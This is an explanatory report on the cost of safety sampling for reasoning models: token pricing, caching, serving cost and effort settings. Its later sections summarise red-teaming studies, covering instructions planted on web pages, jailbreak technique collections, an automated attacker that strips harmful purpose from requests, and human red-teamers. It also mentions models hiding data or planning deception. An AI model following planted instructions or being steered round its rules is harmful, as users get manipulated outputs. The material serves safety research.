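# Is Extra Inference Compute for Safety Sampling Worth Its Cost When Reasoning Tokens Dominate the Bill?

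## Safety sampling, reasoning tokens and the cost question

Safety sampling means asking an AI system for two or more complete answers to the same request and using the whole set to return a safer answer or none at all. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. If harmful answers are rare or differ detectably from the rest, a set of answers provides information that a single answer doesn't.

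Safety sampling costs money for every answer it generates, including the ones nobody reads. Reasoning models make this more expensive because they write out long reasoning before they answer, and a second answer usually needs a second round of reasoning. Whether the added safety justifies the added expense depends on which parts of a request account for most of its cost.

### From prompt to invoice

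Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. OpenAI charges a separate rate, listed in dollars per million tokens, for each of three categories: input, cached input and output.

When a program sends a prompt to a model through an API, the hardware first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them in parallel. Next comes decode, in which the model produces its output one token at a time because each token depends on all the earlier ones. At every step, the chips have to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, from memory. One fetch serves many tokens in prefill but only one per request in decode, which is the main reason output tokens cost more than input tokens. Providers reduce this cost by decoding many customers'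 requests together so that they share each fetch, but every request also needs its own memory for the text so far, which limits how many can be grouped.

On price lists from autumn 2026, output tokens very often cost exactly five times as much as input tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long coding and office tasks, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, its most expensive flagship model, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol. The ratio is eight to one for OpenAI's older GPT-5.3-Codex, however, and 3.75 to one at Astra's long-context rates. The frequent use of exactly five looks more like a commercial convention based on a real difference in cost than a measurement of hardware.

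Before answering, reasoning models generate reasoning tokens, in which they break the problem down, try approaches and check intermediate results. These tokens are produced during decode like any others, and providers charge for them as output, although the customer usually cannot see them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands per request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers pay for the full reasoning even when the interface returns only a summary or an empty field. On several current Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, customers cannot turn reasoning off, though the model may skip it for simple requests. Google labels its price "Output price (including thinking tokens)". From here on, "generation" means one complete model output, including both the reasoning tokens and the visible answer.

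OpenAI's guide prints a sample usage record that makes the effect easy to see. The request has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, and 1,024 of the output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the answer. At GPT-6 Sol's rates the bill comes to this:

| Part of the request | Tokens | Rate per million | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 75 | $2 | $0.00015 |
| Reasoning | 1,024 | $10 | $0.01024 |
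| Visible answer | 162 | $10 | $0.00162 |
| Total | 1,261 | | $0.01201 |

The customer pays about 1.2 cents for the request, 85% of it for reasoning. The same request would cost about six cents on Astra, and reasoning's share would still be 85% because Astra has the same ratio of input to output rates. The prompt in this record is very short, though, and longer prompts lower reasoning's share. In the tests behind *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), reasoning accounted for between 28% and 81% of the cost, depending on the model.

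A customer can also pay for the prompt and the reasoning but get no answer, if the model reaches the customer's cap on output tokens while it is still reasoning. OpenAI recommends that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. On Sol that many tokens would cost 25 cents, about twenty times the bill above.

Cached input is the category where repetition earns a discount. When a prompt begins with text that the provider has recently processed, the provider can reuse the stored result of prefill and charge less for it: a tenth of the input rate on OpenAI's flagship models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5. Anthropic works through the example of a coding session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. Leaving aside a small charge for running time, the input costs $0.20 and the output $0.30. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input charge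 falls to just under five cents and the output charge stays where it was, so that output goes from 60% of the token bill to 86%. Nothing similar exists for a fresh generation's reasoning. (Anthropic's recent models do keep the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation and bill it as input later on, but that is old working. A new draw has to produce its own.)

### Price and serving cost

All of these figures are prices charged to customers. They can change independently of serving cost, which is what the provider spends on chips, power and upkeep to produce the tokens. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 tokens at half price to customers who can wait for a batch job, and at double the price to customers who want its fast mode. Some of that spread probably reflects how fully each service uses the hardware. But Google's rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027 without any change in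 how fast the chips run.

A low price per token does not guarantee a low price per request either. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that picks a model for each request, found that nominally cheaper models can cost more in total because they generate more tokens.

Outsiders can estimate serving cost by running openly available models on their own machines. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) put the full cost of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips at $1.013 million over five years, or about $0.38 a minute, and divided that by the number of tokens the server produced. The cost per token therefore depends mostly on the server's speed. At 1,000 tokens a second, for example, a million tokens would cost about $6.33, and at 10,000 a second, about 63 cents. The calculation assumes a busy machine, and the three authors warn that intermittent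 use raises the cost per token. They also work for Lenovo, which sells servers, so their comparisons with cloud prices need some caution.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. For models on local hardware, they multiplied the measured time of each request by a rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour, excluding time the GPU spent loading or idle. For hosted models, they used the providers' charges. This comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between local and hosted models, but it shows little about what hosted models cost to run, because it uses the price charged for them.

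The cost of safety sampling depends on who runs it. A company that builds its product on someone else's model pays the list price for each extra generation. A provider that samples its own model pays the serving cost, plus whatever the same chips would have earned from other customers in that time. Those lost earnings are close to zero when demand is low, but when chips are scarce they bring the provider's total cost close to the list price.

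### What counts as safety sampling

In this report, safety sampling means that a system draws two or more full generations for one request in order to return a safer answer or abstain. To abstain is to return no answer because no candidate met the safety rule.

One main form of safety sampling filters or ranks candidate answers. A safety filter, which may be another model or a fixed rule, passes or blocks each one. Alternatively, a scoring model ranks them and the system returns the highest-ranked one, a method called best-of-N. Either way, the filter or scoring model must be able to tell whether an answer is safe by examining it.

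The other main form requires agreement between models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses cases where examining an answer does not reveal that it is unsafe. Its example is three generated pictures of a horse in a meadow, one of which hides a made-up credit card number that nobody could find from the picture alone. That picture can still be identified by comparing probabilities, because the model that hid the number assigns it a much higher probability than the other models do. The algorithm therefore returns an answer only if several models give it similar probability, and otherwise abstains. This rejects good answers that only one model would have produced. Kalai and colleagues accept that loss because the one exceptional model could also be the malicious one.

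Letting a model reason for longer is different from sampling several candidates. OpenAI's interface has an effort setting that runs, on some models, from "none" to "xhigh", and a higher setting generally lengthens the reasoning within a single generation. The model may catch its own mistake as it reasons, but the system still ends up with one candidate and nothing to compare it with.

Checking one answer with a classifier isn't safety sampling either. A classifier is a model, often a small one, that labels a finished answer safe or unsafe. Its input is much longer than its output, so most of its work is cheap prefill. A system can use a classifier as the filter in safety sampling, but it must also run a second full generation. A system that generates a second answer only after a filter blocks the first therefore counts as safety sampling only on the requests where that happens.

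Developers also draw several answers and take a majority vote to improve accuracy. The bill looks the same as for safety sampling, but the purpose is different, so findings about accuracy apply to safety only by analogy.

### Two opposed intuitions

People who look at an invoice like the one above can come away with opposite views about paying for another generation.

On one view, a further cost for safety is tolerable because reasoning has already made requests expensive. The sample request costs 1.2 cents with reasoning and would cost under 0.2 cents without it. A customer who chooses reasoning has accepted nearly a sevenfold increase in the hope of a better answer (assuming the visible answer would have been the same length). Doubling the bill for safety looks modest by comparison, and the amount is still one or two cents. Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about models that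 pursue goals of their own. They write that few existing techniques robustly prevent this, so the additional costs of their method may be worthwhile. They don't give a dollar figure.

The opposite view holds that duplicating the most expensive part of a request is the worst way to spend money. In the sample request, a second generation means paying again for the reasoning tokens, which made up 85% of the bill. The discount for cached input applies only to the prompt, which was about 1% of the bill, and a filter that reads only visible answers doesn't check most of what the customer paid for. The extra samples may also repeat the original error. Zhang and colleagues asked ten models 30 questions about contracts, repeating each question twelve times with small changes to the rest of the prompt. GPT-6 Astra gave the same label all twelve times on 28 of the questions, and on six of those the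 label was wrong. A thirteenth call would probably not correct any of the six. These were reading errors rather than dangerous answers, so the comparison is loose, but repeated sampling would also fail if a model consistently gave unsafe answers to a request.

The tolerant view assumes that willingness to pay for reasoning indicates willingness to pay for safety. But a customer who pays for reasoning gets a better answer himself, whereas much of the harm that safety sampling might prevent would be rare and fall on other people. The sceptical view assumes that the most expensive part of sampling is also the worst value, which may be wrong. If a model settles on a harmful course during its reasoning, redrawing only the visible answer would be cheaper but would keep that course, so the reasoning would be the part worth redrawing despite its expense.

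The views also concern slightly different questions. The tolerant view is about whether customers could bear the cost, while the sceptical view is about what else the same money would buy. An extra generation could be affordable and still be worse value than a classifier that catches most of the same answers for a fraction of the price.

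## What a second full generation adds to the bill

A second generation can reuse only the provider's processing of the prompt, so for a short prompt like the one in OpenAI's sample request, it costs almost as much as the first. Reuse saves a larger share of the cost when the prompt is long and the output is short. Many agent requests fit this pattern because agents carry a long history from one step to the next.

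### The cost formula

Suppose that a request has I prompt tokens, and that the model generates T reasoning tokens and A answer tokens. The provider charges p_in per input token and p_out per output token. One generation then costs

C₁ = p_in × I + p_out × (T + A)

A second generation from the same model incurs the whole output charge again, but the prompt may qualify for the cached-input rate, which is the normal input rate multiplied by a discount factor c. Anthropic sets c at 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and at 0.1 for most of its other models. Each further generation therefore costs

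c × p_in × I + p_out × (T + A)

plus the cost of scoring. Let S be everything the system spends on scoring the two answers, and let σ be the prompt's share of the first generation's cost, p_in × I / C₁. The cost multiplier for two generations is then

2 − (1 − c) × σ + S / C₁

The subtracted term is the entire saving, and it cannot exceed the prompt's share of the original bill. As output comes to dominate the bill, σ approaches zero and the multiplier before scoring approaches 2. For N generations, the multiplier before scoring is N − (N − 1) × (1 − c) × σ, which likewise approaches N.

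The multiplier falls to 1.5 only when the prompt is very long. At Opus 5.5's rates, the prompt would need more than 5.5 times as many tokens as the reasoning and answer combined, or about 53,000 tokens for a model that generates 9,500. If a provider halves all its rates, the extra generation costs half as much, but the multiplier stays the same.

T and A have to be averages, since the second generation may use more or fewer reasoning tokens than the first. The formula also assumes that every generation ends in an answer. Zhang and colleagues counted failed attempts in their costs, and a budget for safety sampling should include them too. If one generation in ten hits its token cap before answering, a system that needs two complete candidates has to start 2.2 generations on average.

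### A long-reasoning request

The table applies the formula to Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It leaves out the cost of scoring and the surcharge for caching a prompt.

| Request | One generation | Added cost | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long reasoning: 2,000 prompt, 9,000 reasoning, 500 answer | $0.1980 | $0.1904 | 1.96 |
| Agent step, context new: 100,000 prompt, 1,000 reasoning, 300 answer | $0.4260 | $0.0460 | 1.11 |
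| The same agent step, context already in the cache | $0.0460 | $0.0460 | 2.00 |
| Long reasoning, with only the answer redrawn | $0.1980 | $0.0122 | 1.06 |

In the long-reasoning request, the prompt costs 0.8 cents and the output 19 cents. The cache cuts the second prompt charge by 95%, to 0.04 cents, but this saves little because the prompt is such a small part of the bill. Two generations cost $0.388 in total, and that figure would be the same after rounding if the second prompt reading were free. Eight generations would cost about $1.53.

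Customers who can wait for answers can use Anthropic's half-price batch rate, at which two generations cost about 19 cents, slightly less than one generation at the standard rate. Someone who now pays the standard rate without needing immediate answers could therefore switch to batches and add a second generation at no extra cost. Two batch generations still cost 1.96 times as much as one.

Scoring adds very little to the bill if a small model does it. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If it reads the prompt with one answer at a time and returns a ten-token verdict for each, scoring both answers costs about a twentieth of a cent in total. If Opus 5.5 does the scoring instead and spends 2,000 reasoning tokens on each answer, each check costs five cents, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.47.

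### An agent step

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. In the table's agent step, the model reads 100,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier results and generates only 1,300. If all that context is new, the first generation costs 42.6 cents, 40 of them for the prompt. The second adds 4.6 cents, or 11%, because the provider charges only two cents for the repeated prompt.

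Most agent steps don't start with new context, however. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resends the full context with every request, and Anthropic charges the cached rate for whatever it has already processed. When the whole context is cached, the first generation costs only 4.6 cents, and a second doubles the total.

The added cost is 4.6 cents either way, and only the starting bill differs. The multiplier alone can mislead, because the agent with the higher multiplier costs about a fifth as much in total. A typical step falls between the two. If 95,000 tokens come from the cache and 5,000 are new, the first generation costs 6.5 cents and the multiplier is 1.71. The near-doubling is therefore the more realistic figure for budgeting a long session, even though agent prompts are so long.

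Long contexts can also make scoring more expensive than sampling. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when its prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. A scorer that read the agent's whole context plus one candidate would slightly exceed that threshold and cost about five cents per candidate, more than the second generation. Giving the scorer only the last 20,000 tokens would reduce this to about 0.2 cents, but it could then miss something relevant from earlier in the session.

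### Conditions on the prompt discount

The 1.11 multiplier depends on a cache hit, and Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input rate to store a prompt for five minutes. A customer who would not otherwise have used the cache pays 50 cents instead of 40 to store the agent's context. The two generations then cost $0.572, which is 1.34 times the cost of a single uncached generation but still far less than the $0.852 for two uncached ones. In the long-reasoning request, the surcharge raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.97.

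Whether a second request can use the cache also depends on timing. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the provider stores the prompt only once the first response starts. Two requests sent at the same moment therefore both miss the cache, and Anthropic advises customers with parallel requests to wait for the first response to begin before sending the rest. The cache's five-minute lifetime runs from the start of the request, so if a response takes four minutes, a follow-up request has about one minute left to start. A system that draws a second generation only after a filter blocks the first could easily miss that window when the model reasons for a long time.

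Anthropic also offers one-hour cache storage at twice the input rate. For the agent step with new context, this would bring the cost of two generations to $0.872, slightly more than running both without the cache. The one-hour option saves money only from the third generation on.

Some interfaces return several candidates from a single request, which avoids the timing problem. ZenMux, which resells access to other companies' models, describes such a setting for Google's Gemini models and says customers pay for every candidate's output but typically for the input only once. A reseller's description is weak evidence of how Google itself charges. Paying for the input once means c = 0 in the formula, which at Opus 5.5's rates would lower the agent step's multiplier from 1.11 to 1.06 and leave the long-reasoning request's at 1.96.

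The discount disappears when the second generation comes from a different model, as it does in consensus sampling. One model can't reuse another's stored processing of a prompt, so the second model must read the prompt at its own full input rate. The second generation may still be cheaper overall. Claude Sonnet 5.5 charges half of Opus 5.5's rates for input and output, so if it generated the same number of tokens on the long-reasoning request, the multiplier would be 1.5. But if Sonnet reasoned for 18,000 tokens instead of 9,000, the multiplier would go back up to 1.95. Agarwal and colleagues estimate each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on test requests by its list prices. A buyer who mixes models for safety would need to measure token use in the same way.

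### Redrawing only the answer

Reasoning accounts for 18 of the 19.8 cents in the long-reasoning request, so keeping the reasoning and redrawing only what follows would avoid most of the cost of a second generation. A new 500-token answer would cost one cent, plus about a fifth of a cent for the model to read the stored prompt and reasoning at the cached rate. This would add 6% to the bill instead of 96%. If the provider charged the full input rate for the 9,000 reasoning tokens, the increase would be about 23%.

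Outside customers may be unable to sample a second answer from the same reasoning. Providers of closed models usually hide the full reasoning, so the customer has no text to send back. A customer can ask for another answer in a second turn, but the model would then have its first answer in context and might reason all over again. The provider can restart generation from any point, as can anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware.

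A redrawn answer also inherits any error in the reasoning behind it. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, measured how often a fresh continuation can correct reasoning that has gone wrong. They took 40 failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at mathematics and science problems. They cut each attempt off at four points and let the model continue 64 times from each of the 160 points. At 76 of the points, none of the first eight continuations reached the correct answer, and at 48 of those 76, none of the 64 did.

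At the other 84 points, at least one of eight continuations succeeded, so the model could often recover from flawed reasoning. But Lee and colleagues restarted the model partway through its reasoning, when it could still notice the mistake and change course. It has much less opportunity to do so when only the answer is resampled after the reasoning has finished. The experiment also measured correctness on hard problems rather than safety, and whether a model refuses a dangerous request may not depend on its reasoning in the same way.

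Resampling only the answer seems most useful when the reasoning is sound but the answer's wording is dangerous, for instance when one answer includes a hazardous detail that another leaves out. If the reasoning already contains a plan to deceive the user, the second answer will probably follow it too. A provider could also keep the first half of the reasoning and resample everything after it. This would add about 51% to the bill in this example, but any problem in the first half would remain.

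### What the provider pays

A provider that samples its own model pays for machine time instead of tokens. Lee and colleagues measured prefill and decode speeds separately for three open models on one Nvidia H200, a chip they priced at $3.49 an hour. The last two columns convert their measurements into dollars.

| Model | Prefill, tokens per second | Decode, tokens per second | Prefill cost per million | Decode cost per million |
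| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 66,200 | 5,166 | $0.015 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40,115 | 4,056 | $0.024 | $0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22,564 | 2,824 | $0.043 | $0.34 |

A generated token takes between 8 and 13 times as much machine time as a prompt token, but price lists usually set the ratio at five, so reusing the prompt saves the provider even less than list prices suggest. On Qwen3-14B, the long-reasoning request takes about 3.45 seconds of chip time, including 0.09 seconds for the prompt. A second generation that skipped the prompt would raise the total to 6.8 seconds, or 1.97 times as much. Still, one generation costs only about a third of a cent, and two cost about two-thirds of a cent.

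These are small models, and Opus 5.5 is surely more expensive to run. Lee and colleagues also measured each speed once and used that measurement in all their calculations, so their figures don't measure how cost changes with load. For a provider that runs one extra generation among many others, the added cost depends mostly on load.

### Batching and memory

Qwen3-14B has about 14 billion weights, which take up roughly 28 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. The chip must fetch all of them at every decode step. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes per second, or all the weights about 170 times a second, so if it served a single request, it would produce at most about 170 tokens a second. Lee and colleagues measured 2,824 tokens a second, more than 16 times as many, which is possible only if many generations share each fetch.

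This grouping, called batching, can make an extra generation very cheap. If the chip is decoding for ten requests when it has room for thirty, an eleventh generation uses weights that the chip is already fetching and arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Extra generations stay cheap until the chip runs out of arithmetic capacity or memory.

Memory often runs out first. Based on Qwen3-14B's published dimensions, each token of a generation in progress takes about 160 kilobytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, and the weights leave about 113 gigabytes free, enough for roughly 690,000 tokens. That would fit about 60 full-length copies of the long-reasoning request, but only six full-length copies of the agent step.

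However, serving software such as vLLM, the open-source program Lee and colleagues used to draw their samples, can store a prompt once and share it among several generations for the same request. For the agent step, this nearly doubles the number of generations that fit in memory, from six to about twelve. For the long-reasoning request, sharing saves only about 9% of the memory, because each generation fills most of its space with its own reasoning.

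To share a prompt between generations that run at different times, a provider must keep the prompt's stored results in memory between them. Anthropic keeps them until the cache entry expires, then deletes them. For a 100,000-token prompt on Qwen3-14B, the stored results would occupy about 16 gigabytes, which could otherwise hold someone else's generation. That probably explains part of the surcharge for storing prompts and the higher price of the hour-long option. Running both generations at once avoids having to hold the results between them.

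### Delay and throughput

Running both generations at once also keeps the user's wait short. If an H200 decodes 32 long-reasoning requests together on Qwen3-14B at the speed Lee and colleagues measured, each request receives about 88 tokens a second, and its 9,500 tokens take about 108 seconds. If one customer adds a second generation, 33 generations share the chip. Even if the chip's total output doesn't rise, each generation takes only about 111 seconds. Running the two generations one after the other would take that customer about 216 seconds.

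The delay stays small only if other customers don't also request a second generation. If all 32 requests had one, 64 generations would share the chip, and each would take about 215 seconds for the same total output. The provider could keep the old speed only by adding a second chip. At full load, the H200 can finish about 1,040 long-reasoning requests an hour with one generation each but only about 530 with two, so a second generation uses almost as much throughput as another request.

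If the system compares the two generations before answering, the user also has to wait for the slower one. If reasoning lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a third of the mean, this increases the expected wait by about 19%. An API customer who runs the agent step twice might add to the wait by delaying the second request so that it can reuse the cached prompt. An H200 running Qwen3-14B takes about 4.4 seconds to read a 100,000-token prompt, so a delay of a few seconds could save the customer 38 cents. For the long-reasoning request, the same delay would save less than a cent.

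### When marginal cost falls below list price

Marginal cost is what one more generation adds to the provider's spending or takes away from its income. On idle machines, that is little more than the cost of electricity. The provider could use such machines overnight, or whenever it keeps some free for a sudden rush.

When machines are full, the marginal cost of a second generation can reach the list price, which is 19 cents of output for the long-reasoning request on Opus 5.5. But the provider would have good reason to displace its least profitable work first. Postponing a half-price batch job loses at most 9.5 cents, or nothing if the job can run later in the night. If the machines are full for a third of the day and the second generation displaces only batch work, the average cost would be about three cents plus electricity. No provider publishes the figures needed to check this estimate.

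If safety sampling became permanent and covered most requests, the provider would have to buy more hardware, and the relevant cost would be that of a new, heavily used server. Wani and colleagues ran six open models on their own server and compared the cost with cloud prices. A million tokens from Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model, cost $0.14 on the server and $3.60 in the cloud. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were $0.19 and $0.37. Across all six models, the cloud price was 2 to 26 times the cost of running the hardware.

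Those ratios shrink when the server is often idle. For Gemma 4 31B, the advantage disappears when usage falls to about half the server's capacity. For Qwen3.5-397B, it lasts until usage falls to about 4%. The spread in the ratios also suggests that competition has pushed some cloud prices much closer to cost than others, so the largest ratio is not a safe estimate for a closed model like Opus 5.5.

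Spare capacity helps least if a provider samples every request twice. Demand for the second generations would peak at the same hours as demand for the first, so the provider would have to buy enough machines for the doubled peak. Much of that new hardware would be idle at night, which would raise the cost of each token it produces. A provider can avoid that expense by sampling only some requests twice, or by doing so only when it has idle machines, but users who ask at busy hours then get less protection.

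## How the cost compares with reasoning, and what safety reasoning already buys

A second generation nearly doubles the bill for a long-reasoning request because reasoning makes up most of that bill. Reasoning's share of the bill varies widely between requests, as do the effort settings that buyers choose. A buyer could instead spend the same money on a higher effort setting for a single generation, and longer reasoning has some safety benefits of its own.

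### Measured reasoning shares

Wani and colleagues calculated reasoning's share of the total cost. They used list prices from late May 2026 and token counts from 151 runs on seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. Across the runs that used reasoning, the median share was 94.7%, and in several it exceeded 99%. The low shares came mostly from runs at low effort and from tasks with long final answers.

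At the median, the prompt and the visible answer together make up only 5.3% of the cost. Generating a second response would multiply such a bill by at least 1.95, even if the provider reused the prompt for free.

The reasoning share also rises with effort. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6, had a reasoning share of 76.7% at high effort and 85.5% at xhigh, the next setting. Both figures are from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

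The range of 28% to 81% in *The Embedder's Dilemma* is lower mainly because its tasks were different. The 37 tasks included sorting short texts into categories, rating how similar two sentences are, and finding the right document in a collection. For the search tasks, the prompt contained the whole collection of 82 to 415 documents. At a reasoning share of 28%, the prompt could account for as much as 72% of the cost. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate, as the paper assumed, two generations could then cost as little as 1.35 times as much as one.

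In a third measurement, from *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026), turning on reasoning in the small model Qwen-4B raised its token use 4.5-fold and its accuracy by 24.1%. If the visible answer stayed the same length, reasoning made up about 78% of the output. The true share is probably higher, because a model often does some of its working in the answer when reasoning is off.

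### Benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Benchmark questions are typically short and deliberately hard, and their answers may be a single letter or number, which pushes up the reasoning share. Production requests often have long prompts. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports prompts ranging from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, while most outputs had between 10 and 1,000. Most requests generated fewer tokens than their prompts contained.

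In the same data, DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, had the highest ratio of output to input. *ServeGen* (2025), an analysis of requests to commercial services, also found that R1's outputs were longer and more variable than those of ordinary models. Many R1 requests came from multi-turn conversations, where the prompt grows with each turn.

Reasoning can account for less than half the bill, even for an ordinary request. Suppose the prompt has 5,000 tokens and the output has 1,000, of which 800 are reasoning, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Reasoning is then 40% of the bill, and a second generation with a cached prompt multiplies the bill by 1.55. If nine-tenths of the prompt was already cached before the first generation, reasoning is 67% of the bill and the multiplier is 1.92.

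*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest published count of usage, analysed 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. According to a summary by XAGI Labs, *OpenRouter's State of AI*, reasoning models went from handling none of this traffic to more than half of it. That figure counts all the tokens those models handled, including prompts, so reasoning could still be a modest share of each request. The same summary says that input tokens quadrupled over the year while output tokens tripled, mostly because of programming.

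A share of around 95% is therefore about right for short, hard questions. The average across all production traffic is probably well below that, though the share rises back towards 95% for agents that reuse a cached context.

### A second generation against the next effort setting

A buyer who wants a better answer can raise the effort setting instead of drawing a second generation. Which is cheaper depends on how many more tokens the higher setting uses. That follows from the efficiency score Wani and colleagues report for each step, which is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, divided by the factor by which generated tokens increase. When GPT-5.5 goes from high to xhigh on GPQA Diamond, accuracy rises by 0.3 points and the score is 0.175, so the model generates about 1.7 times as many tokens (0.3 / 0.175).

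Rounding in the 0.3 alone would allow a factor anywhere from 1.4 to 2.0, so the estimate needs a check. The two settings score 1.147 and 0.683 against a model without reasoning, which implies a factor of at least 1.68. If the prompt and the visible answer cost the same at both settings, the reasoning shares of 76.7% and 85.5% imply a factor between 1.6 and 1.8, and the whole request costs about 61% more at xhigh. The table applies the same method to the other steps.

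| Model and benchmark | Effort step | Tokens, as a multiple of the lower setting | Change in accuracy, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | high to xhigh | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | high to xhigh | at least 1.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | medium to xhigh | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | medium to xhigh | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | medium to xhigh | 3.3 | −0.5 |
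| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | high to max | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | high to max | 1.6 | +2.4 |

In four of the seven steps, the higher setting used more than twice as many tokens, so it cost more than two generations at the lower setting. Accuracy fell in two of those four steps. Wani and colleagues suggest that further reasoning may lead a model to abandon a good answer it has already reached.

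Some of the gains are also too small to trust. The 0.3-point gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to less than one question out of 198, and the 2.3-point gain on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, amounts to less than one question out of 30. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions) and MMLU-Pro (12,000 general-knowledge questions) are more reliable.

Other experiments suggest that much reasoning does little to improve the answer. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, turning reasoning off or down cut generated tokens on the search tasks by 54% to 96%, and four of six models did as well or better. Zeng and colleagues trained small models to drop reasoning that contributed little. On four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen-8B's average fell from 6,252 tokens per problem to 1,476, while its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. Four generations from the retrained model would together use fewer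 tokens than one from the original.

### The argument from an already large bill

A buyer who pays for xhigh effort accepts a 61% higher bill for 0.3 points of accuracy. On the tolerant view of cost described earlier, that buyer should also accept a second generation for safety, which costs somewhat more but protects against something worse than a wrong answer.

The size of the existing bill doesn't support this conclusion, because the bill shows what the buyer has spent in total and the decision depends on what the next dollar buys. The first thousand reasoning tokens may have been worth far more than they cost, and the last thousand may have been worth nothing. Many buyers also never used these figures to choose their effort setting. If xhigh wasted money for their purposes, they should lower the setting, but the waste doesn't give them a reason to buy anything else.

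A second generation is a worse purchase when the bill is large. For the long-reasoning request on Opus 5.5, which uses 9,000 reasoning tokens, a second generation costs about 19 cents. With 1,000 reasoning tokens, it would cost about three cents. If it lowers the chance of harm by the same amount in both cases, the buyer pays about six times as much for the same safety with 9,000 tokens.

Part of the argument holds, as a point about consistency. Suppose a request costs 20 cents at high effort. Paying 12 cents more for 0.3 points of accuracy comes to about $40 for each additional correct answer. A buyer who knowingly accepts that price, and who thinks one harmful answer is ten times as bad as one wrong answer, should be willing to pay $400 to prevent a harmful answer. At 19 cents each, second generations would then be worth buying if they prevented at least one harmful answer in about 2,100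 requests. But whether they prevent that many can't be determined from the invoice.

The figures support shifting money from longer reasoning to a second generation more strongly than they support spending more overall. Two GPT-5.5 generations at high effort cost at most a quarter more than one at xhigh. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, two generations at high effort use about a quarter fewer tokens than one at maximum effort, and each high-effort generation is more accurate on average. A buyer using maximum effort there could switch to two high-effort generations and spend less, provided that the longer reasoning was not itself improving safety.

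### Longer reasoning under attack

The main early evidence that reasoning improves safety came from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models. They varied how long the models reasoned and how many resources the attacker had, then measured how often the attack succeeded. They gave the models no special training against these attacks, so any improvement came from longer reasoning alone.

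Many of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore part of the prompt, which the attacker used to push it towards a particular wrong number. In another, the model had to answer a question from a web page on which the attacker had planted instructions. On most of these tasks, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, because with very little reasoning the model could fail to carry out the attacker's more complicated instructions.

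Longer reasoning gave mixed results on requests for harmful information. The model's resistance to a fixed collection of 35 known techniques for getting round safety rules improved almost continuously as reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning made little difference against an automated attacker that could revise its request up to 25 times, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity than to weakness, because the attacker would strip the harmful purpose out of a request until only general information remained, which the model's rules allowed it to provide.

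The distinction also matters for safety sampling. If a model gives an answer because its rules permit it, the model will most likely give the same answer for the same reason when sampled again.

OpenAI also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its rules, without telling them how long the model was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average is based on only 20 successes, so the small differences among the middle levels mean little. Prompts that had worked at one level also transferred less well to models that reasoned longer. At the lowest level 36% worked, compared with 19% at the highest, but the top three levels were within two points of one another.

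If every attempt had the same chance of success, going from the lowest level to the highest cut that chance from about 9% to 4.4%. That reduction may be enough against a casual user, but a determined attacker could cancel it by trying twice as often.

### Models that show their reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the exercise on twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They set a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made a model stop reasoning and answer when it reached its budget, and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

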